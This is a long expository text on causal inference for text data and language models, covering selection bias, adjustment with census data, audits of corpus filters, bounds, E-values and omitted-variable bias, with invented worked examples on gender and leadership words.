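McMilin identifies gender as a sufficient adjustment set and advises against conditioning on access, even if it were available, because this would associate date with gender. That is correct for access alone, but also conditioning on date blocks the path this association opens, so access and date together form a second adjustment set. The second set matters because the masked gender task removes gender from the text but leaves the date.

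### When the selected data are enough

In *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) proved that an analyst who has only the selected cases can calculate P(y | x) for the whole population if and only if S and Y are independent given X in the graph. Then P(y | x) = P(y | x, S = 1), and no correction is necessary. Otherwise, no method will work without further assumptions or data, however large the sample.

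A filter that uses only the text around the gap passes this test, because selection then depends only on X. McMilin's graph fails it, because the path S ← Z ← G → Y remains open when X is fixed.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that recovery is impossible by constructing pairs of worlds that have different populations but produce identical selected data. In the invented collection of biographies, for example, the 900 men and 100 women from the early period could have come from 10,000 men and 10,000 women with entry rates of 9% and 1%, or from 18,000 men and 2,000 women who all had a 5% chance of entry. We can't tell from the collection which world is the real one. We can dismiss the second only because we know from other sources that about half of the population were women.

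### Adding data about the population

Bareinboim and colleagues also extended the back-door criterion to selected data. In the simplest case, the adjustment set contains no descendants of X and has to

- block every back-door path from X to Y,
- make S and Y independent once X is also fixed, and
- be recorded both in the corpus and in an unselected source, such as a census.

Access and date satisfy the first two conditions in McMilin's graph. Back-door adjustment gives

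P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z, w) P(z, w)

where the sum runs over all values of z and w. Entry depends only on access, so among people with the same access and date, those in the corpus have the same distribution of pronouns for a given text as everyone else. Therefore P(y | x, z, w) = P(y | x, z, w, S = 1), and

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z, w, S = 1) P(z, w)

The corpus supplies the first factor and the census the second.

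In the following invented population, each period has 10,000 men and 10,000 women. People with high access have a 10% chance of having a biography, and those with low access have a 1% chance.

| Period | Access | People | Biographies | Women's share of biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | High | 5,000 | 500 | 20% |
| Early | Low | 15,000 | 150 | 60% |
| Late | High | 8,000 | 800 | 50% |
| Late | Low | 12,000 | 120 | 50% |

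Women have 29% of the early biographies and 50% of the late ones. Suppose the pronoun always matches the person's gender, and a particular wording occurs in all four groups. Weighting the groups by their shares of the population gives

P(she | do(x)) = 0.125 × 20% + 0.375 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 50%

which is the true share of women. Adjusting for access alone would create a small gap. High access accounts for 32.5% of the population, so a text that occurs only in the early period would get 0.325 × 20% + 0.675 × 60% = 47%, while one that occurs only in the late period would get 50%.

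The census can supply even less. Correa, Tian and Bareinboim, in *Generalized Adjustment Under Confounding and Selection Biases*, showed that sometimes only part of the adjustment set needs outside data. In McMilin's graph, the distribution of dates at each level of access is the same in the corpus as in the population, so

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z, w, S = 1) P(w | z, S = 1) P(z)

Only P(z), the share of people at each level of access, has to come from outside the corpus. The same information is enough to recover the ordinary prediction P(y | x), because selection is independent of every other variable in the graph given access. A developer could weight each document by the inverse of its chance of entering the corpus, here 10 for high access and 100 for low access, and train the model on the weighted corpus.

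The weighting has to happen before or during training, because a finished model gives only P(y | x, S = 1), which already averages over levels of access in the proportions found in the corpus. Nobody can recover the probability for each level from that average.

These results depend on access being the only direct cause of entry. If old records were also more likely to be lost, W would have its own arrow to S, and the census would have to supply P(z, w). If editors preferred men even when access was equal, as Klein and Konieczny suspect of Wikipedia, G would have an arrow to S. Women's share would then be distorted within every row of the table, and recording access and date would not be enough.

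Recording gender would work in all three cases:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, g, S = 1) P(g)

If "she" always refers to a woman and "he" to a man, the right-hand side is the population's share of each gender, whatever the text. For a text that leaves gender open, the answer is then about one half, and calculating it requires neither a corpus nor a model. McMilin reaches a similar conclusion in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, which considers reweighting the model's predictions with outside data and finds that, for such texts, only a weight of zero would remove the dependence on the date.

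### Recording access in a corpus

The first factor in the formula requires a value of z for every document, so a census cannot make up for a corpus that doesn't record z. Even usable dates are often missing. For *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, McMilin started with about 730,000 Wikipedia biographies, but only about 105,000 had a birth date, a birthplace and a gendered word. Keeping only complete records introduces further selection, as McMilin acknowledged.

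Access to resources is harder to record because it is not a single measurable quantity. Gururangan, Card and colleagues came close to recording it for one kind of text in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They collected 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools and used each school's ZIP code to find local house prices, education levels and the rural share of the population. They also rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3, which scores a page by its resemblance to Wikipedia, books and popular web articles.

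Schools in richer, more urban and better educated areas had higher average scores. With the other factors held constant, the probability of being "high quality" was 1 percentage point higher for each of these differences:

- 14 points more of the population living in urban areas
- 17 points more adults with a university degree
- house prices twice as high

Each of these effects is modest, but they add up. The regression predicts a gap of about 11 points between a fully urban area and a fully rural one if the urban area also has a share of graduates 40 points higher and house prices four times as high. All the recorded factors together explain only 14% of the variation between schools.

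The more serious limitation for undoing selection is that these variables describe areas rather than individual authors, so a poor student in a rich area would count as having high access. Recording students' own circumstances would be more accurate, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographics on a large scale would amount to invasive surveillance.

In *Correcting Sociodemographic Selection Biases for Population Prediction from Social Media*, Giorgi, Lynn and colleagues (2019) combined the tweets of 6.06 million people with census data to predict heart disease deaths, suicides, life satisfaction and self-rated health in American counties. They estimated each user's age, gender, income and education from the tweets, then weighted users by their group's share of the census population divided by its share of the county's Twitter sample.

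Without weighting, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.640 with the real figures. Weighting by age reduced this to 0.487 and weighting by income to 0.599, while weighting by education raised it to 0.648. All six attempts to correct for several variables at once made the predictions worse.

Giorgi and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in the estimated demographics and to groups with very few users. Some counties had only about 100 users, so one person could receive a very large weight. The results improved when the researchers rescaled the estimates to match national surveys of Twitter users and merged groups until each had at least 50 members. Weighting by income then gave 0.674, although weighting by age still did slightly worse than no weighting. These tests show that a valid formula can give poor results when one of its variables is a rough estimate. They measure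 how well the corrected text predicts health, so they do not directly measure how much selection bias remains.

### Groups that selection leaves out

The formula also requires every group in the population to have some chance of entering the corpus. If nobody with low access had a biography, P(y | x, z, w, S = 1) would be undefined for low access, and no weight could replace the missing texts.

Very small groups cause almost as much trouble. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues searched 12 training corpora for African American Language, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. Their classifier found it in 0.007% of the documents in RedPajama and 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational content. Each of the FineWeb-Edu documents it found would need a weight of about 1,100 for them together to make up 1% of the corpus.

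Such a weight would also multiply the classifier's mistakes. When native speakers checked a sample from the corpus C4, they found features of African American Language in only 45% of the texts the classifier had given a probability of 0.5 to 0.6. Among those above 0.9, the figure was 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. Weighting can't make a group's documents representative of how the group writes, even when it corrects their number.

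### Texts that state their date

The text "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" occurs only with the year 1953, so overlap fails and P(y | x, z, w, S = 1) is undefined for every other year.

Compressing the text, as *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* proposes, would not help here. It would have to discard the date, and holding the date fixed blocks the longer back-door path.

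One solution is to study a narrower cause, such as the wording apart from the date, which can stay the same from year to year. But this doesn't measure the effect of the date itself. Adjusting for gender avoids the problem because a text that leaves gender open can describe a woman or a man. An analyst who only needs the prediction P(y | x) can also avoid it by weighting documents by access, which doesn't require each text to occur in every period.

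### What corpus documentation could supply

Curators control one stage of selection, the filtering of web pages, and have the pages from before and after it, so they could publish each filter's retention rate by group or release a random sample of the unfiltered pages. The sample would serve as the outside data in the formula for this stage.

Deas and colleagues examined two versions of C4, one of which omits pages containing any word on a list of banned terms. Comparing the versions shows that this filter removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those classified as African American Language.

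In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison for authors, using the pages on which 10.3 million websites describe their owners. They applied ten filters for quality or English to other pages from the same sites. With a GPT-3-style quality filter, removing the lowest-scoring 10% of pages removed 33% of those by home inspectors, and keeping only the top 10% kept 38% of those by news correspondents. Pages from less prestigious occupations generally had slightly lower quality scores. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages linked to Eastern Asia as those linked to Northern Europe, partly because it treated multilingual pages as insufficiently English.

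This kind of documentation would supply place and occupation for many authors, but not everything McMilin's graph requires. Lucy and colleagues could assign a country to 63% of the websites. They did not examine gender or race, because website owners seldom state them and guessing could introduce errors.

A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), does cover gender. It applied four filters to sentences from the web. C4's list of banned words flagged 61.4% of sentences that mentioned women and 47.3% of those that mentioned men. It flagged 76.8% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. Two human annotators reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the content that the filters flagged.

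These rates can't be used to weight a corpus, because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. That restriction alone can create a difference between groups. Suppose the list flags 6% of all sentences about men and 6% of those about women, while the other filters flag a further 6% about men and 4% about women. Among flagged sentences, the list would account for 50% of those about men and 60% of those about women, even though it flags both groups at the same rate overall. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing how often word lists flag each group. Those rates would help undo the selection only if they also covered the sentences that no filter flagged.

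Documentation should also specify what the filter reads. If a filter reads a whole page and the model predicts a pronoun from one sentence of it, the filter's decision may depend on clues to gender elsewhere on the page. In that case S and Y are not independent given X, and selection can distort the prediction even if the filter never uses the author's identity directly.

Developers still filter data strictly. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers scored pages on how suitable they were for school education, then kept only the top 50% in one late phase of training and the top 35% in the next. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a widely used set of filters kept 13% of the data. In its experiments on a small pool of web text, training was "surprisingly resilient" to low-quality data. If this also holds for large models, developers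 could keep more pages from rarely selected groups without losing much performance.

Even complete records of filtering would only let a developer reconstruct the unfiltered web. In McMilin's account, most of the selection happens earlier, before anyone writes about a person. Correcting for that stage requires data on people who never appeared on any page, which a curator can't get by keeping better records of the crawl.

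## What can be concluded when a confounder was never recorded?

In the invented corpus of business and family texts, adjusting for genre reduced the gap in leadership words from 34 percentage points to 10. Now suppose the corpus has no genre column. The analyst knows only that 90 of the 500 texts about women (18%) and 260 of the 500 texts about men (52%) contain leadership words. These counts limit the effect of the subject's gender to a range but don't determine its exact size. The analyst can also calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to produce the whole gap.

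### One table, many possible effects

The four corpora below would all produce the same counts. In each, half the texts are business texts and half are family texts. Women are the subject of 20% of the business texts and 80% of the family texts. The middle columns give the share of texts with leadership words, and the last column gives the effect of having a woman rather than a man as the subject.

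| Corpus | Business, women | Business, men | Family, women | Family, men | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18% | 52% | 18% | 52% | −34 points |
| B | 50% | 60% | 10% | 20% | −10 points |
| C | 63.3% | 63.3% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 0 |
| D | 70% | 65% | 5% | 0% | +5 points |

In corpus A, genre has no influence on vocabulary, so there is no confounding and the raw gap is the effect. Corpus B is the original example. In corpus C, gender has no effect, and the gap arises only because most texts about men are business texts:

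- women: 0.2 × 63.3% + 0.8 × 6.7% = 18%
- men: 0.8 × 63.3% + 0.2 × 6.7% = 52%

In corpus D, writers use leadership words slightly more often for women, although the raw gap points strongly the other way.

The effect is therefore not identified, and even its direction is unknown. More texts of the same kind would not determine either, because all four corpora give the same two rates. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) states more generally that data cannot validate the assumption that an analyst has controlled for all confounding.

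### Bounds without assumptions about confounding

The counts still rule out some effects. In 1990 the economist Charles Manski showed how to find limits on the effect when the cause and the outcome each have two values. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) gives the derivation, which starts from the fact that each text shows only one of two possible results. A text about a man shows whether it contains leadership words, but not whether it would have contained them if it had been about a woman.

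Let q be the unknown share of the texts about men that would have contained leadership words if they had been about women. Let r be the share of the texts about women that would have contained them if they had been about men. Each group makes up half of the corpus, so the rates for the whole corpus are

- if every subject were a woman: 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × q
- if every subject were a man: 0.5 × 52% + 0.5 × r

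Both q and r can be anything from 0% to 100%, so the first rate lies between 9% and 59%, and the second between 26% and 76%. The effect of making the subject a woman rather than a man therefore lies between 9 − 76 = −67 points and 59 − 26 = +33 points.

Each limit is the effect in some possible corpus, though that corpus could be strange. The effect is −67 points if every text about a man that has the leadership words would lose them with a woman as its subject, and every text about a woman that lacks them would gain them with a man as its subject.

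Without data, the effect could be anywhere between −100 and +100 points, so the counts halve the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls such bounds informative for this reason. But when the cause and the outcome each have two values, the remaining range is always 100 points wide and includes zero. A larger corpus narrows the confidence interval around each limit but doesn't bring the limits closer together.

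### Assumptions that narrow the range

*Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) describes two assumptions that narrow the bounds on an effect without reducing them to a single value. One, monotone treatment response, is that the cause never pushes the outcome in the unexpected direction. Here it would mean that making the subject a woman never adds leadership words to a text, so the effect could be negative or zero but not positive.

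Monotone treatment selection is the assumption that if all the texts had subjects of the same gender, whichever it was, the texts now about men would contain leadership words at least as often as the texts now about women. This is true in corpus B, where most texts about men are business texts. It follows that q is at least 18% and r is at most 52%, so the effect cannot be more negative than the raw gap of −34 points.

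We can also assume a limit on how far the unknown rates are from the observed ones. If q is within 24 points of 18% and r is within 24 points of 52%, the effect must be negative. The direction of the effect is certain whenever the limit is smaller than the raw gap.

| Assumption | Possible effect, in points |
|---|---|
| None about confounding | −67 to +33 |
| Monotone response | −67 to 0 |
| Monotone selection | −34 to +33 |
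| Monotone response and selection | −34 to 0 |
| Unknown rates within 24 points of the observed ones | −55 to −10 |

An outside source of variation can also help. Suppose an editor asked for 90% of subjects to be women in some randomly chosen weeks and 10% in the others, and the request changed nothing else. Only a tenth of the texts from the weeks with mostly women leave the result for a woman unknown, and only a tenth from the other weeks leave the result for a man unknown. Combining the two kinds of week therefore gives a range at most 20 points wide.

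All these assumptions come from knowledge of how people wrote and chose the texts. The 24-point limit is the hardest to defend, because few people have an opinion about how often a text would have used leadership words if its subject had been someone else. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* therefore favours quantities that specialists can judge directly. In its example of a drug for Chagas disease, the quantity is the probability that a patient's blood test becomes negative without treatment.

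### The E-value

Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unrecorded confounder must be to change the conclusion. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, trace the idea to a 1959 argument about smoking by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. If smoking is harmless but smokers have nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, some other cause of cancer must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and nobody had found such a cause.

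VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this reasoning into a single number, the E-value. It uses the risk ratio, which is one rate divided by another. In the corpus without genres, the risk ratio is 52 / 18 = 2.89. Two further ratios describe the strength of a hidden confounder:

- RR_EU is the largest ratio between how common any value of the confounder is among texts about men and how common it is among texts about women.
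- RR_UD is the largest ratio between the rates of leadership words at two values of the confounder, among texts about people of the same gender.

Such a confounder can change the observed risk ratio by at most the factor

B = RR_UD × RR_EU / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

In corpus B, business texts make up 80% of the texts about men and 20% of those about women, so RR_EU is 4. Among texts about women, leadership words are five times as common in business texts as in family texts. Among texts about men, they are three times as common. RR_UD is the larger of these two ratios, 5. The formula gives B = 20 / 8 = 2.5, so adjusting for a confounder this strong could reduce the observed risk ratio of 2.89 to no less than 2.89 / 2.5 = 1.16. The true ratio is 40 / 30 = 1.33.

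The E-value is the strength at which B equals the observed risk ratio RR if both associations are equally strong:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2.89, the E-value is about 5.2. An unrecorded variable whose associations with gender and with leadership words are both weaker than 5.2 cannot account for the whole gap. One association can be weaker if the other is stronger. In corpus C, genre accounts for the whole gap even though its association with gender (RR_EU) is only 4, because its association with leadership words (RR_UD) is 63.3 / 6.7 = 9.5. But under Cornfield's condition, a variable cannot account for the whole gap if either association is below 2.89, however strong the other is.

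VanderWeele and Ding illustrate the method with a study in which formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as breastfed ones. The study adjusted for social status, income and other variables but not for smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among mothers who did not breastfeed, B would be 1.6 and the ratio would still be at least 2.4. The E-value is 7.3. For an association between breastfeeding and childhood leukaemia, with a risk ratio of 0.80, the E-value is only 1.8. (For ratios below 1, the formula uses the inverse.)

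They recommend also reporting the E-value for the end of the confidence interval closer to no effect. If the 1,000 invented texts are a random sample, the 95% interval for the risk ratio is about 2.35 to 3.55, and the E-value for its lower end is 4.1. A larger sample with the same rates would raise this figure towards 5.2 without making confounding any less likely.

### How the number is misread

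An E-value of 5.2 is a transformation of the risk ratio. It contains no information about which confounders exist, so it does not show that the effect is probably real. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating the probability that confounding exceeds the threshold. Readers usually want to know this probability, but it depends heavily on the analyst's prior beliefs about confounding, because the analyst cannot determine its strength from the data alone.

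A confounder that reaches the E-value threshold may not explain the gap, because the formula describes the worst case. A rare confounder with the same ratios would cause less bias. The E-value also leaves out measurement error and selection bias, so for a web corpus it doesn't account for associations created by choosing which texts to include.

The E-value also depends on which outcome is counted. Counting the texts without leadership words gives rates of 82% for women and 48% for men, a risk ratio of 1.71 and an E-value of 2.8. Both E-values are correct, because a confounder's association with having leadership words differs from its association with lacking them. However, treating an odds ratio as a risk ratio is a mistake when the outcome is common. The odds ratio here is 4.9, which would give an E-value of 9.3. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* advises taking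 the square root of the odds ratio first, which gives an E-value of 3.9.

An effect in percentage points is not enough to calculate an E-value. For example, Elazar and colleagues estimated the top-companion effect at 18.5 points for BERT-base. A rise from 2% to 20.5% would have an E-value of 20, but a rise from 41.5% to 60% would have one of only 2.2.

Researchers have no agreed threshold for a large E-value. Xiang and colleagues gave four chatbots the results of published medical studies and asked them to calculate and interpret 11 E-values. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated all of them correctly. But for an E-value of 3.69, two chatbots judged that confounding was "unlikely" to explain the result, and the other two answered "possibly". For an E-value of 1.83 from the same study, all four answered "possibly", whereas the study had concluded that such confounding was not very plausible.

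Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, showed that the E-value can mislead in both directions. They used records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study painkillers and later psychiatric diagnoses, and treated 14 recorded variables as the complete set of confounders. They could then hide some of these variables and compare the resulting estimate with the true one.

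With all 14 confounders hidden, the risk ratio was 1.24 instead of 1.15, a bias of 7%. Its E-value was 1.79, but the actual strengths of the hidden confounders were much higher, at 9.93 for the painkillers and 261 for the diagnoses. An analyst who found 1.79 reassuring would have greatly underestimated the confounders. Using their actual strengths, the analyst would have calculated that the true ratio could be as low as 0.13, and might have abandoned data that were only slightly biased.

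The strengths are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of all the hidden variables, even if hardly any patient has them. The same applies to a text corpus without metadata, where the genre, publisher, period, audience and author are all unrecorded. Some rare combination of these may make a leadership word almost certain, while another makes it almost impossible.

VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, suggested looking for better data if hidden confounders could plausibly increase the probability of the outcome fivefold. Sjölander and Greenland disagree, because even effects that large can produce little bias. They accept the E-value as a quick check when the concern is one known confounder. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, also consider it most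 useful in that case, or when the analyst has adjusted for every known confounder. They doubt that data with three or four important hidden confounders can give a reasonable estimate at all, and many text corpora are like this.

### Benchmarking against recorded variables

VanderWeele and Mathur recommend judging whether a threshold is high by comparing it with the associations of recorded variables, which is called benchmarking. Suppose the invented corpus records whether each text appeared before 2000. Early texts are 1.5 times as common among texts about men, and leadership words are twice as common in one period as in the other. A hidden confounder of the same strength would have a B of 1.5 × 2 / 2.5 = 1.2 and could reduce the risk ratio only from 2.89 to 2.41.

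The comparison is useful if the analyst has reason to believe that nothing hidden is much stronger than the period. But genre, with ratios of 4 and 5, is much stronger, and the analyst could not learn this from the period. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) warns that benchmarks cannot rule out confounding. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) adds that they place no limit on the real confounder unless the analyst assumes that the hidden and recorded variables are effectively interchangeable. Curators may record the date because it is easy to find, which is no evidence that it matters as much as what they left out.

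Benchmarks can be wrong even when that assumption is true. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) simulated a recorded and a hidden variable with identical properties. Using the recorded variable's apparent strength to judge the hidden one substantially understated how much confounding the hidden variable could cause. A formal correction recovered the right values in this simulation.

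A linear example shows one way this can happen. Let A and B be independent variables with a variance of 1, and let

- cause = A + B + noise, where the noise also has a variance of 1
- outcome = A + B

In an example where the cause has no effect on the outcome and the confounders A and B are equally important, B was never recorded. A regression of the outcome on the cause and A then gives A a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 1. The cause is a collider of A and B, so holding it fixed makes them negatively related, which lowers A's coefficient when B is left out. An analyst who assumes that B is as strong as A appears to be will underestimate B by half.

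The measure of relative strength can introduce another error. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) considers a large pool of variables split randomly and equally into recorded and hidden groups. A sensible measure of the hidden group's relative importance should then be close to 1. At least one measure that the paper examines is not, because it treats recorded and hidden variables asymmetrically. A value of 1 on such a measure therefore does not mean that the hidden variables are as strong as the recorded ones.

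### Omitted variables in language models

*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to models trained on one set of texts and used on another. Omitted variable bias is the error from leaving a relevant variable out of an adjustment. In the paper's setting, a developer has labelled texts from a source, such as Reddit, and unlabelled texts from a target, such as another social network, and wants to know how well a model will perform on the target.

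Some missing variables are outside the text, such as the characteristics of the person who wrote or labelled it. Other information is in the text but missing from the model's representation of it, such as irony that a human reader might recognize. A better representation could recover the irony, but not a characteristic of the writer that left no trace in the text.

The usual adjustment gives more weight to source texts that resemble the target. The weight α(h) is the probability of the representation h in the target divided by its probability in the source. A second model, g(h), predicts the loss, a number that is higher when the main model's answer is worse. The estimate of the average loss in the target is

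average over source texts of α(h) × (loss − g(h)) + average over target texts of g(h)

This estimator is doubly robust, meaning it is correct if either the weights or the predicted losses are correct. But the weights and predicted losses both use only h. Lin and colleagues call these the "short" versions, while the "long" versions would use the whole text and the variables outside it. They assume that the long versions would be sufficient, which requires that texts that agree on all these variables have the same expected loss in the source and the target, and that every combination found in the target is possible in the source.

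The difference between the short and long estimates is then at most

ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

Suppose a classifier makes mistakes on 10% of formal comments and 50% of casual ones, and its representation contains no information about formality. Half of the source comments are formal, compared with 20% of the target comments, and the source and target are otherwise alike.

| Term | Meaning | Can the data show it? | Example |
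|---|---|---|---|
| σ | Typical error of the short model in predicting the loss | Yes | 0.46 |
| ν | Typical size of the short weights, equal to 1 if source and target look the same and larger if they differ | Yes | 1 |
| C_Y | Square root of the share of the remaining variation in the loss that the omitted variables explain | No | 0.44 |
| C_D | Square root of the proportional increase in the average squared weight when the omitted variables are included | No | 0.6 |
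| ρ | Correlation between the changes that the omitted variables make to the predicted loss and to the weights | No | 1 |

The short estimate is the source's error rate, 30%. The true rate in the target is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%, and the product of the five terms is 0.12, exactly the missing 12 points. If formality affected mistakes but was equally common in both places, C_D would be zero and so would the bias. The same is true if formality differed between the places but had no influence on mistakes. (The paper defines ρ as a squared correlation, but the formula requires the ordinary one.)

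Since nobody knows ρ, C_Y and C_D in practice, Lin and colleagues choose maximum values for them and add the resulting product to the estimated loss. The sum is a worst-case loss, which a developer can report or try to minimize during training. For common tasks such as regression, classification and text generation, Lin and colleagues derive a version in which g predicts the label instead of the loss, which makes training easier.

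### Experiments with the bound

The first experiment tested GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on mathematics problems. The source was MATH, a collection of high school competition problems, and the targets were two altered versions from MATH-Perturb. One version keeps the logic of each problem and changes surface details such as the numbers, while the other changes the logic. Lin and colleagues built the adjustment with six representations: the word-category dictionaries LIWC and Empath, the smaller language models BERT, RoBERTa and MiniLM, and GPT-4.1 itself.

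The usual adjustment gave overly optimistic estimates for both targets, especially the one with altered logic. The researchers had the true results, so they could increase the product ρC_YC_D until the worst case matched them, and use that value to measure what each representation omits. The omitted variables were much stronger for the problems with altered logic, where GPT-4.1's own representation had the lowest upper estimate. Most other representations had values of ν² close to 1, which suggests that they barely distinguished the altered problems from the originals. For Empath, the estimate of ν² was a large negative number, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the source and target hardly overlap.

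This procedure always finds a value that closes the gap, so the match does not confirm the framework. The most obvious omitted variable is whether GPT-4.1 saw a problem in training. Lin and colleagues expected the model to have seen the MATH problems but not the altered ones. If that is true of every problem, the variable has one value throughout the source and another throughout the target. This violates the overlap assumption, and no finite C_D describes it.

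The other experiments used the worst case as a training objective:

- **Amazon reviews.** The source was reviews of musical instruments and the target was reviews of office products. The researchers generated an artificial label from ten LIWC features and hid a random selection of those features in each of 100 runs, so they knew the true strength of the omitted variables. The stronger these were, the more the new objective improved on the usual adjustment.
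- **EmoBank.** Annotators had rated how positive sentences sounded on a five-point scale. The source contained sentences that their writers intended to be positive, and the target contained those intended to be negative. The improvement was largest when ρC_YC_D was about 0.8.
- **Hate speech.** The source was comments from Reddit and the target was comments from Gab, another social network. The improvement was largest at about 0.06.

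In the last two experiments, the researchers tried 11 values of the product. Performance improved at first, then declined as the objective became too pessimistic. The researchers concluded that much of the difference between the EmoBank sets is invisible to the model, but little of the difference between Reddit and Gab is.

The improvement on EmoBank may have another cause. In the regression version, the weights include the model's own prediction, so the penalty also discourages large predictions. The target sentences are less positive than the source sentences, so unless the ratings were centred first, lower predictions could help there even without any omitted variables. The models trained in the experiments were also simple linear ones, so the results do not show that the method would improve the training of a large language model.

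A developer without labels from the target cannot search for the best value this way. Lin and colleagues suggest benchmarking against a richer representation. They treated the output of MPNet, another language model, as the long version and measured what the simpler representation had lost relative to it. This can detect lost information that MPNet retains, but both representations miss any characteristic of the writer that is absent from the text, so the benchmark is of little use for assessing such variables.

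### Performance is not a causal effect

Lin and colleagues' framework bounds a model's performance under changed conditions, not a causal effect of bias. A model's error rate could double on a new website without any change in how it treats women and men, or stay the same while the model treats women worse than men on both websites.

However, the framework extends a theory that Chernozhukov and colleagues developed for causal effects. Lin and colleagues applied that theory to text in their earlier work on isolated effects. For causal effects, the same five terms limit the difference between the adjusted effect and the raw gap. In the leadership example, the weights now compare texts about women with texts about men, rather than a source with a target. A text about a woman has a weight of 1 divided by the share of texts about women, and a text about a man has a weight of −1 divided by the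 share of texts about men. Including genre means calculating these shares within each genre.

For corpus B, σ is 0.446 and ν is 2. Genre has a C_Y of 0.36, a C_D of 0.75 and a ρ of 1. The product of all five is 0.24, which matches the 24-point difference between the raw gap of 34 and the effect of 10. For a hidden variable to explain the entire gap, its ρC_YC_D would have to be at least 0.38, while genre's is 0.27. The analyst can calculate σ, ν and the 0.38 threshold without the genre column, but needs that column to calculate the 0.27.

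## Can the missing variable be inferred from the text?

The invented corpus of business and family texts has no genre column, but a reader can usually tell which genre a text belongs to. An analyst could use a classifier to predict each text's genre and then adjust for the prediction. Adjusting for a confounder predicted from the text removes much less confounding than the classifier's accuracy suggests.

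### Adjusting for an imperfect label

Suppose the classifier mislabels 20% of the texts at random, regardless of the subject's gender and the vocabulary. Of the 100 business texts about women, 80 get the label "business", and so do 80 of the 400 family texts about women. The full table becomes

| Predicted genre | Texts about women | …with leadership words | Texts about men | …with leadership words |
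|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 160 | 48 (30%) | 340 | 196 (57.6%) |
| Family | 340 | 42 (12.4%) | 160 | 64 (40%) |

Each label covers half of the corpus, so back-door adjustment with the predicted genre gives

- women: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 12.4% = 21.2%
- men: 0.5 × 57.6% + 0.5 × 40% = 48.8%

Adjusting for a label that is 80% accurate reduces the gap from 34 points to 27.6. The true effect is 10 points, so the adjustment removes only about a quarter of the confounding. The comparison within each label still mixes the genres, since half of the "business" texts about women are really family texts, compared with 6% of those about men. A classifier with a 10% error rate would leave a gap of 21.2 points, and one with a 5% error rate would leave 16.4.

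*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (a 2026 paper on model-made labels) notes that small, roughly random errors in a variable mainly weaken its estimated coefficient. An analysis therefore tends to understate the effect of a supposed cause measured with such errors, but if the errors are in a confounder, the adjustment is incomplete and the supposed cause's effect can look much larger than it is.

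An analyst who knows the classifier's error rate can correct the estimate. Among the 90 texts about women that contain leadership words, 48 have the label "business". If b of them are actually business texts, then 0.8b + 0.2(90 − b) = 48, so b = 50, as in the original table. Repeating this for the other counts recovers the effect of 10 points. The calculation assumes that the classifier makes mistakes equally often for women and men, and for texts with and without leadership words.

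### Gender as a hidden confounder on Twitter

*Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints* (Landeiro and Culotta, 2017) was an early attempt to repair the labels. It extended a robust classifier that needs the confounder's value for every training example and that Ding, Sheng and colleagues later applied to clinical notes. One task was to predict from 6,000 people's tweets whether they were in New York or Los Angeles, and the other was to predict whether 4,084 people smoked. Gender was the confounder in both, and the researchers made its correlation with location or smoking differ between the training and test data.

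The researchers measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases the classifier finds. Adjusting for recorded gender raised the F1 score for location from 0.79 to 0.85 on test data where the correlation was weaker than in training. The score fell quickly as the researchers added errors to the gender labels. Its standard deviation across different shifts, which is lower for a more robust classifier, rose from 0.028 without errors to 0.062 with 20% errors.

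Their repair, correlation matching, has five steps:

1. Train a gender classifier on a separate set of people whose gender is known, and estimate the variance of its errors, V_e.
2. Predict gender in the main training data and calculate its correlation r′ with the label, such as location.
3. Estimate the true correlation as r′ × √(1 + V_e / V_z), where V_z is the variance of the predictions minus V_e.
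4. Go through the predictions in order of confidence and flip a person's gender if this brings r′ closer to the estimate, stopping when the difference no longer shrinks.
5. Apply back-door adjustment with the revised labels.

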